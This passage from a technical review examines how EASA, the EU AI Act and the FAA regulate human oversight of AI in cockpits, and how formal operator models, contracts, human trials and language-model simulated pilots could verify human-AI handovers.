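EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn much of this guidance into detailed specifications. It covers only Level 1 and 2 systems that learn from data. A second proposal will connect these general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

EASA expects users to understand the system's limits and to be able to intervene safely, according to its statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The system also has to explain its results in a way that suits the user's job. EASA's 2026 conference paper adds that the person needs a workable role, with suitable training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from a failure. Placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA suggests that authorities ask, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" Boeing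 would have struggled to defend its assumption that pilots would immediately recognise an MCAS failure if asked that question.

The 2024 concept paper is more specific about what a manufacturer should write down:

- who will use the system, what they are responsible for and whether they will cooperate or collaborate with it
- what training, qualifications and skills the manufacturer assumes they have
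- which goals and tasks they will share with the system, and how the work is divided
- how they will use it in realistic scenarios, including ones in which the AI isn't performing as expected.

Together these make up a descriptive operator model, though EASA doesn't use that term. Once the model is written down, an authority can challenge it, but the manufacturer still has to show that real users match it.

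The proposal also rules out learning during operation. This would bar a copilot from adjusting its warnings to a pilot's answers in flight, as one version of the air taxi copilot did. The manufacturer would have to retrain the copilot on the ground and introduce the new version as a controlled change. This makes it easier to keep an operator model valid, because the machine that pilots trained with stays the same between updates.

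EASA plans to extend the framework to generative AI later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, so the first proposal does not cover a copilot based on a language model. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and Level 3 (EASA, 2026). The air taxi copilot's hand-written rules are a form of symbolic AI.

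The consultation on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal, which was planned for 2026.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority. This is an objection to Level 2 itself, since a Level 2 system can select and carry out actions. EASA answers that the pilot can override the system at any time. Whether this protects the pilot's authority in practice depends on how quickly pilots notice an action they would have rejected.

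### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it.

The Act doesn't impose this duty directly on aircraft manufacturers. Instead, Article 108 amends EU aviation law so that regulators must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, when they write certain aviation rules. EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to those requirements.

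A stop button lets the pilot intervene, but it isn't evidence that the pilot will recognise the need to press it. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were free to reject them. If "effectively" is to mean anything in a cockpit, a manufacturer will need evidence of how often pilots catch the system's errors. In Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, over-reliance moves from the ethics part of EASA's guidance to the human factors part. This is sensible because engineers can measure over-reliance in a simulator and redesign the system to reduce it.

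### The FAA's four categories

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) applies to all automation, including AI. The FAA classifies tasks rather than whole aircraft, and considers "autonomous aircraft" too broad a term to base requirements on. Each task belongs to one of four categories:

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
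|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, but perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all possible conditions | No | No |

Supervised automation relies heavily on the pilot's attention, because the pilot has to watch a machine that usually works, notice when it doesn't, and correct the problem or take over. Alternative automation removes the need to watch, but the pilot still needs to be able to do the task and will get worse at it by rarely doing it.

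When a machine performs a task autonomously, the manufacturer no longer needs an operator model for that task, but the machine has to handle every condition it could meet. The FAA points out that pilots traditionally deal with situations the designer did not foresee, and that this becomes difficult or impossible once a task is autonomous. There is also no method yet for deciding which skills a pilot no longer needs.

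The FAA also acknowledges that traditional methods for assessing system failures don't consider the range of pilot behaviour. This omission was a central weakness in the 737 MAX assessment. The framework makes the manufacturer responsible for a design that is safe with the "expected pilot performance and behavior", but it doesn't specify how to find out what behaviour to expect.

### One function under both schemes

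When bad weather closes an aircraft's destination, the crew has to divert and compare runway lengths, fuel, weather and passengers' connections. The European research project HAIKU has built a prototype AI system to help with this decision. At EASA's conference in September 2026, the company Kairós Aeroespacial presented a cockpit system for comparing options.

The classification depends on what the system does after it has compared the airports. These are the results of applying each regulator's definitions to five possible designs:

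| Design | EASA | FAA | What the manufacturer needs to show about the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an airport, and the crew enters the route | 1B | Assistive | They notice a bad recommendation and can find a better airport |
| Enters the new route once the crew approves | 2A | Supervised | They also notice a wrongly entered route and correct it in time |
| Shares the planning, and can take over or hand back parts of it | 2B | Supervised | They also know who has each part at every moment |
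| Diverts without supervision, but the crew can override it and do the task | 3A | Alternative | They can still plan a diversion after months without practice |
| Diverts without supervision, and the crew cannot do the task | 3B | Autonomous | They can manage the rest of the flight around its decision |

The two schemes draw attention to different weaknesses. EASA separates the second and third designs, while the FAA puts them in one category, although a changing division of work creates a new way for the crew to be confused. But the FAA asks directly whether the pilot can still do the task, which makes loss of skill harder to overlook.

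The FAA's answer also depends on how the manufacturer defines the task. If the task is "divert the aircraft", the first design is assistive, because the crew makes the decision and enters the route. If the task is "rank the available airports", the software does all of it and the crew checks the result, so the same design counts as supervised. The FAA says engineers may need to break a large task into smaller ones, but a manufacturer could choose whichever division leads to easier requirements.

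To test the first design, researchers could plant wrong recommendations in a simulator, such as an airport whose runway is too short when wet, and count how often airline crews accepted them. For the second design, they would also plant errors in the route and time how long crews took to find them, because a crew that agreed with the choice of airport might not look closely at the route.

### Models or tests with people?

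EASA's 2024 guidance calls for a written account of the users and their tasks, and the FAA's framework calls for the designer to define the pilot's role. Both the account and the definition are descriptive models of the operator. Neither EASA's objectives for the account nor the FAA's framework calls for a simulation or formal model of the pilot. A manufacturer could offer one as supporting evidence, but nothing in either document suggests that it could replace observing pilots.

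Researchers preparing for these rules rely on people. The EUROCONTROL paper sets out 165 human factors requirements in eight areas, and its author tried them on three AI prototypes, two for cockpits and one for a control tower. The HAIKU project has used these prototypes in simulations with licensed pilots and controllers. Design teams found the requirements acceptable and useful, but that doesn't show that a system meeting all 165 will be safe.

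EASA lets human checking replace other evidence in one case. Its 2026 paper suggests that an AI tool an approved organisation uses in its own work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output. This is reasonable if the check is independent, but independence is as hard to assume here as it is when a person checks an AI adviser. An authority would need to know how the person checks the output, as well as that the check happens.

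### The dispute over "teaming"

The FAA advises against the words "teaming" and "assistant". It argues that automation is a tool, and that language that makes it sound like a person can give pilots a wrong mental model of what it can do. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety contains the same principle. For example, a pilot who thinks of an AI copilot as a colleague might expect it to mention any traffic it detects, and wrongly take its silence to mean it has detected none.

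EASA introduced the term "human-AI teaming" for systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. It argues that people need to coordinate with such systems in ways they don't with ordinary tools. The person and the system may have to agree on a goal, exchange information and reassign tasks, and EASA wants designers to plan for this. The word "tool" can also mislead, because few people expect a tool to take over part of their job while they are doing it.

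Researchers also disagree about the teammate metaphor. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) cites Shneiderman's warning that treating AI as a teammate could lead people to lose control of it. The paper still regards human-AI teaming as a real change in how people work with machines, but argues that even the most advanced systems should not have the final say.

EASA's distinction between fixed and changing divisions of work is worth keeping, and it doesn't depend on the word "team". In its 2026 paper, EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI cooperation or collaboration", replacing the 2024 edition's "human-AI teaming". The FAA cites no experiment showing that the word changes what pilots expect. Researchers could test this cheaply by describing the same system to one group of pilots as a teammate and to another as a tool, then comparing how well the two groups predict its behaviour.

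### EASA's study of flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers approached EASA with two ideas for reducing the crew of large airliners, which now need at least two pilots. In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, there would be only one pilot for the whole flight. Better automation, help from the ground and a system for detecting an incapacitated pilot were meant to make up for having one fewer pilot at the controls.

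EASA commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes one part of that research, in which crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich over nine test days in September 2024. The captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger gradually became more ill, and the lone pilot had to judge when to call the captain back. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed. Both scenarios required a difficult decision about diverting.

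The captain returned about two minutes after the call. A 15-minute recovery period followed, during which the captain was not allowed to act or take part in decisions, because people think poorly just after waking.

The 15 minutes are an operator model with a fixed delay. The captains waited in a briefing room or coffee bar instead of sleeping, so the trial could show how a crew copes with the delay but not how well a captain who has been asleep thinks after it. The pilots also knew that something would cut the rest period short, so those flying alone were probably more alert than they would be on a quiet night over the Atlantic. Rutten and colleagues used questionnaires, video and simulator data to study workload, awareness and decisions, but said they had too few participants to estimate how likely any hazard was.

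EASA finished the research in June 2025. It found that a level of safety equivalent to two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (quoted in ALPA's *New Aeromedical Study Raises Critical Safety Concerns Over Proposed Reduced Crew Operations*, 2025).

ALPA, the largest airline pilots' union, sees this as confirming that an airliner always needs two pilots in the cockpit. It also cites an aeromedical study that identified four problems. No current technology can reliably detect that a pilot has become incapacitated, or monitor whether a lone pilot is fully alert. Researchers lack the data to predict how the arrangement would affect fatigue, especially between 2 and 6 in the morning. A lone pilot will sometimes need the toilet, which could end the other pilot's rest.

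ALPA's president calls the idea "not only unsafe, it's insane". EASA found only that equal safety had not been demonstrated, which does not show that the idea is dangerous. The international pilots' federation, quoted in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, accepts that this finding is "not a final verdict". Pilots' unions have jobs to protect, but the gaps ALPA lists are still real obstacles to a safety case.

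Supporters of letting one pilot fly while the other rests had to prove that it was as safe as flying with two pilots, so evidence about people could stall the idea even without precise error rates. Approval would take much more evidence. A manufacturer that wanted an AI copilot to cover for the resting captain would have to measure how often a lone pilot makes an error that a second pilot would have caught, how many of those errors the AI system catches, and how well captains make decisions in the first minutes after they wake.

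## What must a model contain to verify a human-AI team?

To verify a human-AI team, a model must cover time, probability and a person's beliefs together. None of the 12 entries in Wang and Pinto's 2023 table of formal operator models covers all three. Five include time, and one of those also includes probability. Three others include beliefs. In a separate table of simulation models, most entries include time but none includes beliefs.

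A check must cover both when the pilot acts and what the pilot believes. Otherwise it could pass a pilot who takes control in eight seconds without knowing what has gone wrong, or one who works out the problem two minutes too late.

The tables leave out the simulation by Rungta, Brat and colleagues, in which pilots, controllers and devices each have their own beliefs. They also leave out work by computer scientists who had combined belief with probability but had not applied this to pilots.

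### Logics that combine belief with probability

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) presents a logic that can express statements such as "the pilot will eventually trust the copilot, with at least a given probability, to complete this task". The logic separates the belief that a partner can do something from the belief that it will do it. This distinction applies to the silent copilot, since a pilot may be right that the copilot can detect other aircraft but wrong that it will mention them.

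Checking statements in this logic is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Beliefs can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the number of situations to examine has no limit. Huang and colleagues found restricted versions that a computer can check.

Much of the difficulty in verification comes from modelling memory. Van der Meyden and Patra (2016), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, proved that even simple statements about one agent's probabilities are undecidable if the agent remembers everything it has observed. At the other extreme, *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (2024) gives a checking procedure for memoryless agents, which act only on the current state. Human operators fall between these extremes, since a driver can remember switching on cruise control but can also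 forget it.

Since the survey, researchers have mostly extended one part at a time. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus*, combine what agents know with what they can bring about. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) uses epistemic logic to help a robot work with teammates who disagree with it about which plans are feasible. Ganeriwala and colleagues' formal model of the air taxi copilot leaves out the copilot's learning. None of these is a validated pilot model that covers time, probability and belief.

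### Eight requirements

The failures described in earlier sections suggest that an operator model may need eight things. Each comes with a test that a model could fail.

| Requirement | Failure it would help to prevent | Test of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in both directions | A copilot stays silent about traffic because it wrongly estimates that the pilot has seen it | Search for this accident with no equipment faults allowed. Then pause a simulator flight, ask pilots what the copilot has detected, and compare their answers with the model's |
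| Communication that can fail and be repaired | A misheard heading survives the readback | Delete, delay and alter each message in turn, and compare how often modelled and real crews recover |
| Handover as a process | A driver grips the wheel without understanding the danger | Stop the model halfway through a handover and check that it specifies who controls what and what each party knows |
| Dependence between human and AI errors | A safety case multiplies two error rates although one sensor fault can cause both errors | Predict how often people will accept wrong advice, then plant some and count |
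| Operators who adapt | Pilots check the machine less after months without a fault | Predict how often people will check after long fault-free use, then measure it |
| AI that changes with updates | A pilot relies on habits learned with an older version | Predict which changes will surprise operators, then test them on the new version |
| Variation between people | A design suits the average driver but not the slowest | Fit the model to one group and predict the slowest tenth of another |
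| A stated range of validity | Engineers use a delay meant for test pilots to predict what airline pilots will do | Give reviewers cases inside and outside the range and see whether they can tell which is which |

The three-second reaction time in aircraft guidance shows why the last requirement matters. Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, trace the figure to an FAA circular of July 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. If the circular had limited the figure to crews who were watching constantly, engineers would have had a reason to question it once autopilots became reliable enough to ignore.

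A model's structure matters as much as its numbers for capturing dependence between errors. If the copilot and the pilot's display both use the same airspeed sensor, the model needs a single variable for that sensor, so that one fault can mislead both the copilot and the pilot. If the model only had a separate error rate for each, it would treat a shared error as a rare coincidence.

Adaptation is harder to represent. Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, argues that verification wrongly treats trust as fixed, and sketches a logic with properties such as

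G (user takes in new evidence → F (user's trust adjusts appropriately)),

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". As written, the property has no deadline, so a pilot who stopped trusting a faulty copilot only after landing would satisfy it. It also describes how trust should change, while an operator model has to describe how trust does change.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates simultaneous changes in trust, shared awareness, uncertainty and the AI system's authority. Trust starts at 0.40 and shared awareness at 0.25. The AI system gains authority as both rise and loses it when uncertainty grows. A simulation like this can show how these quantities might affect each other, but using it in a safety argument would require measuring them in real operators.

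After an update, what operators have learned about an AI system may no longer be true. Suppose engineers replay 10,000 recorded situations and find that the new version of a copilot behaves differently in 40 of them. A random sample of 300 situations would contain only about one of those 40, so researchers should test operators on the changed cases directly.

A model that met all eight requirements would probably be too large to search, and few claims need all eight. For example, an engineer who wants to prove that the copilot never releases the controls before the pilot has taken them doesn't need to model trust. The safety case should state which requirements its claim depends on and why the others don't matter.

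### A handover specification

Suppose an AI copilot is flying when the left airspeed sensor fails, and it asks the pilot to take over. A specification for this handover could be:

- The copilot keeps flying until the pilot has control.
- There is at least a 95 per cent chance that, within ten seconds, the pilot has control and is at least 90 per cent sure that the left airspeed sensor is faulty.
- The copilot lets go only when it is at least 95 per cent sure that the pilot has understood.

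Let f stand for "the copilot is flying", c for "the pilot has control" and h for "the left airspeed sensor is faulty". In van der Meyden and Patra's notation, Pr_pilot(h) is the pilot's own estimate of the chance that h is true. The second item becomes

P≥0.95 [ F≤10 (c ∧ Pr_pilot(h) ≥ 0.9) ].

The outer P is the chance that something happens, and F≤10 means "within ten seconds".

To find the pilot's estimate, an analyst can use Bayes' rule:

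new odds = old odds × (chance of the cue if h is true / chance of the cue if h is false).

The numbers in this example are invented. The pilot knows that a fault in this sensor causes three in ten handovers, so the odds that the sensor is faulty start at 3 to 7. A warning light that is eight times as likely to come on when the sensor is faulty as when it is not raises the odds to 24 to 7, or 77 per cent. A standby instrument that is five times as likely to disagree with the sensor when the sensor is faulty raises them to 120 to 7, or 94 per cent. The pilot needs both cues to be at least 90 per cent sure that the sensor is faulty.

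Now suppose that, within ten seconds, 99 per cent of pilots take control, 95 per cent notice the light and 80 per cent check the standby instrument. If these events are independent, all three happen in

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 75 per cent of handovers.

The design easily passes a check on takeover time but fails the full specification. A spoken message, "left airspeed unreliable", could fix this. If the copilot is 50 times as likely to give that message when the sensor is faulty as when it is not, hearing it raises the pilot's estimate of the probability of a fault to 96 per cent. If 97 per cent of pilots take in the message, the specification holds in at least 0.99 × 0.97 = 96 per cent of handovers. But a pilot who trusts the message this much will be just as sure when the copilot names the wrong sensor, so the analyst must also calculate how often that happens.

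Current tools can check some parts of this specification:

| Part | Formula | Can a tool check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The copilot flies until the pilot has control | f U c, where U means "until" | Yes, with ordinary model checking |
| The pilot has control in time | P≥0.95 [ F≤10 c ] | Yes, with probabilistic model checking |
| The pilot also understands the fault | P≥0.95 [ F≤10 (c ∧ Pr_pilot(h) ≥ 0.9) ] | Yes, if the analyst calculates the pilot's estimates and stores them in the model |
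| The copilot is sure of this when it lets go | Pr_copilot(Pr_pilot(h) ≥ 0.9) ≥ 0.95 | Only in small or restricted models |

*Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou, 2015) describes how PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can handle models in which a decision-maker sees only part of the situation. The method represents what the decision-maker knows as a belief, which is a list of probabilities, one for each state the system might be in. Every observation updates the belief. The exact problem is undecidable, so PRISM calculates a lower and an upper bound on the answer. If the bounds are too far apart, the analyst can repeat the calculation on a finer grid of beliefs.

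According to PRISM's *Partially Observable Models*, however, PRISM can only calculate the probability of an event that the decision-maker can observe. The property language for these models covers the chance of reaching a state and the expected cost or reward on the way. It has no operator for what someone believes, so the analyst has to store the pilot's estimate for each combination of cues. Three cues that a pilot either notices or misses have eight combinations, and 20 have more than a million, even before considering their order.

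PRISM also requires every clock in a timed model to be visible to the decision-maker, though a busy pilot may lose track of how long a warning has been on. Norman and colleagues explain that hidden clocks would turn the model into a game with the passage of time as a second player, and that practical methods for such games are much less developed.

The last part of the specification is the hardest because the pilot and the copilot have different information. Van der Meyden and Patra note that existing tools for an agent's own probabilities handle only restricted formulas, such as those that extend a fixed distance into the future. The ten-second limit helps because a check that starts at one request and ends ten seconds later might fit this restriction, while one that covers the rest of the flight would not.

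Even a successful check would apply only to a pilot who follows Bayes' rule perfectly, which is another form of the logical omniscience problem. Pausing simulated handovers to question pilots, as suggested earlier, would show how far real pilots depart from that rule.

### What each party should be able to see and change

Designers can make the specification easier to meet by displaying otherwise hidden information. Suppose the copilot shows "assuming you know: left airspeed faulty", with a button for "no". The pilot can then see and correct the copilot's estimate of what the pilot knows, instead of having to guess it from the copilot's silence. The model still has to allow for a pilot who doesn't look at the display.

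This is an example of designing for joint activity, in which more than one person or machine contributes to a task. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) argue in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* that designers should support the ways these contributors rely on each other. They reviewed 120 articles and drew up 14 rules of thumb for detecting events, making sense of them, adapting, seeing another's perspective and coordinating.

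One rule is to show data in context. A marathon runner's resting heart rate may be low enough to set off a hospital alarm repeatedly. If the display also shows the runner's usual rate, staff can see that the alarm limit is wrong for this patient. In the airspeed handover, a graph of all the airspeed readings over the past minute would let a pilot see which one had diverged from the others, which the single word "unreliable" would not.

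A pilot should also be able to see the copilot's current goal, the tasks it has now and those it is about to give up. People must be able to give the AI information too. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) gives the example of an algorithm that predicts what an emergency patient will need from health records. The staff know that the patient doesn't speak the local language and will need more help. Unless they can add this fact, the prediction is based on incomplete information.

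The rules for adaptability include deferring to people and adjusting how much the machine intervenes. In a cockpit, these rules could let pilots change the AI copilot's goal, take back one task without switching everything off, or set the copilot to alert them sooner. These controls are useful only if the copilot interprets the pilot's instructions correctly.

*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. A language model, GPT-4o, translated an operator's instruction for a 30-second mission into a logical formula. Software then looked for parts of the mission that were impossible and reported them to the operator. This is a good way to repair an instruction that can't be carried out, but the published formula also contains a translation error. The operator said not to enter area t₁ before reaching goal g₁.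 The translation was

□ (¬t₁ U g₁),

where □ means "at every moment" during the mission. Read literally, the vehicle must always stay out of t₁ until the next time it reaches g₁, so it may not enter t₁ even after a first visit to g₁. The correct formula leaves out the □. Checking whether a mission is possible does not show whether it is the one the operator asked for. If the software translated the formula back into plain words, the operator would have a chance to notice.

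The evidence for the 14 rules is limited. Eight practitioners used a first version to evaluate five designs, and 13 others then each used a revised version on two technologies. Their comments improved the wording, but Jalaeian and colleagues did not measure whether designs that follow the rules lead to fewer accidents. They also warn, in their rule about distinguishable signals, that more information on a display can hide what matters.

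### Four strategies compared

Engineers could deal with the airspeed handover by building richer models of the pilot, relying on contracts about observable behaviour, giving the pilot a simpler role, or testing the design with real people.

Wang and Pinto favour richer models made of parts that engineers can verify separately, in a language that combines time, probability and belief. Such a model can reveal a problem before anyone builds a cockpit. In the example, it showed that a quarter of pilots would take over without understanding the fault. It can also reduce field testing. Wang and Pinto cite an estimate that an autonomous car would have to drive billions of miles to establish its safety by road testing alone.

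But every number in the handover calculation was an assumption about people, and a larger model needs more such assumptions. Wang and Pinto themselves describe general-purpose cognitive models as brittle and laborious to build, and say that simpler statistical models transfer poorly to new tasks. They recommend that the models and results be open to inspection by human factors experts, who are the most likely to notice when a modelled pilot is unrealistic.

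A contract on observable behaviour avoids most of this psychology. It might state that, within ten seconds, 95 per cent of pilots take control and correctly name the failed sensor. Researchers can measure both, and an airline can keep checking them in training. Contracts already work well for equipment. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Rouquette, Pinto and Incer, 2024) uses them to explore designs for a spacecraft rendezvous and an aircraft's thermal system. But a pilot can repeat "left airspeed" without understanding what the failure means for the flight. Without a theory of why pilots respond as they do, engineers also have little basis for predicting what will happen when the display or the copilot changes.

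Giving the pilot a simpler role can remove the need for a fast response. The copilot could keep flying on its other sensors and give the pilot several minutes to diagnose the fault. To decide when a role is too demanding, Sherry and Bashatah compare the time an operator needs with the time available, both of which vary:

chance of failure = cases in which the operator finishes too late / all cases.

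One proposal is to accept a design only if the probability that pilots respond too late is below 0.1 per cent for each hazard. Suppose pilots need 8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and have 15 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. If both times follow independent normal distributions, pilots respond too late in 2.6 per cent of cases, which is 26 times the proposed limit, despite an average margin of 7 seconds.

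Sometimes no operator could respond in time. Sherry and Bashatah analysed ten rear-end crashes from a study of automated vehicles. In seven of them, avoiding the crash would have required braking harder than 0.7 g, and they judged intervention impossible. The sample is small and excludes cases where a driver prevented a crash. Still, a better model of the driver would not have helped in those seven cases, but a car that braked earlier might have. A simpler role for the operator, however, leaves the machine to handle more by itself while the pilot's skills fade.

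Of the four strategies, only tests with people can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to put in a model or a contract. Their main weakness is the number of trials they need. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one pilot in 1,000 responds too late, researchers would need about 3,000 independent trials with no late responses. They would need that many for each hazard, and might have to repeat many of the trials after an update.

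Simplifying the pilot's role is the best starting point because it removes demands that no pilot could meet. Contracts can then cover the remaining responses, at failure rates that tests with people can support. Richer models are most useful for choosing which situations to test. A counterexample from such a model is valuable even if the model's numbers are rough, because researchers can recreate it in a simulator.

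### Language models as simulated operators

If tests need thousands of people, language models might replace some of them. The usual method, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), is to give a model a description of a person, a situation and a questionnaire, and treat its answers as that person's. Researchers have also trained a model, CENTAUR, to imitate participants in experiments. A simulated pilot in a human-AI team could read warnings worded in thousands of different ways, which no formal model can list in advance.

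The evidence so far mostly discourages using language models to simulate operators for validation. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports that different models can give substantially different answers, so a validation result may depend on which model the manufacturer picks. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared models with people recruited online and found that the models were poor at reproducing how people change their minds. This is a serious problem for simulating a handover, where the pilot has to revise a belief within seconds. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) cites a study that calls the simulated users in tests of AI agents "unreliable proxies for human users".

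The evidence better supports using language models to predict the direction of an effect. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), on decisions in operations management, found that the models could predict effects but did not match the spread of people's responses. That may be enough for a designer who only wants to know which of two warnings is clearer, but a safety case usually depends on the slowest or most confused operators. Suppose real pilots take over in a median of 5 seconds, with a spread of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale used earlier for drivers. About 8 per cent of them would need more than 10 seconds. Simulated pilots with the same median but a spread of 0.2 would exceed 10 seconds only 0.03 per cent of the time, about 300 times too rarely.

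None of these studies tested pilots in a cockpit, and newer models may imitate people better. But a more capable model could also be a worse stand-in for a tired pilot, because it would make fewer of the pilot's mistakes. If the simulated pilot and the copilot use the same language model, the simulated pilot might also accept or reject the copilot's wrong explanations for reasons that don't apply to people.

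Sherry and Bashatah use a language model for a narrower job. They had Claude turn a vehicle's user manual into a list of steps for the driver, as the basis for simulating how long the procedure takes. The list omitted the trigger for each step, such as the cue for the driver to "take over immediately". An engineer can correct such an omission before running the simulation, and spotting it is much easier than judging whether a simulated driver's hesitation is realistic.

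Researchers could also use simulated operators to find confusing messages. They would give a copilot's warnings to several different language models, collect the warnings that any model misread, and show those to pilots. Warnings that the pilots understood would waste some of their time but would not make the safety case look stronger than it is. Before a simulated operator replaced any human participants, its developers would have to publish predictions for a new experiment, including the share of people who respond late or accept wrong advice, and then run the experiment. Old experiments are a weaker test because their results may be in the model's training data.
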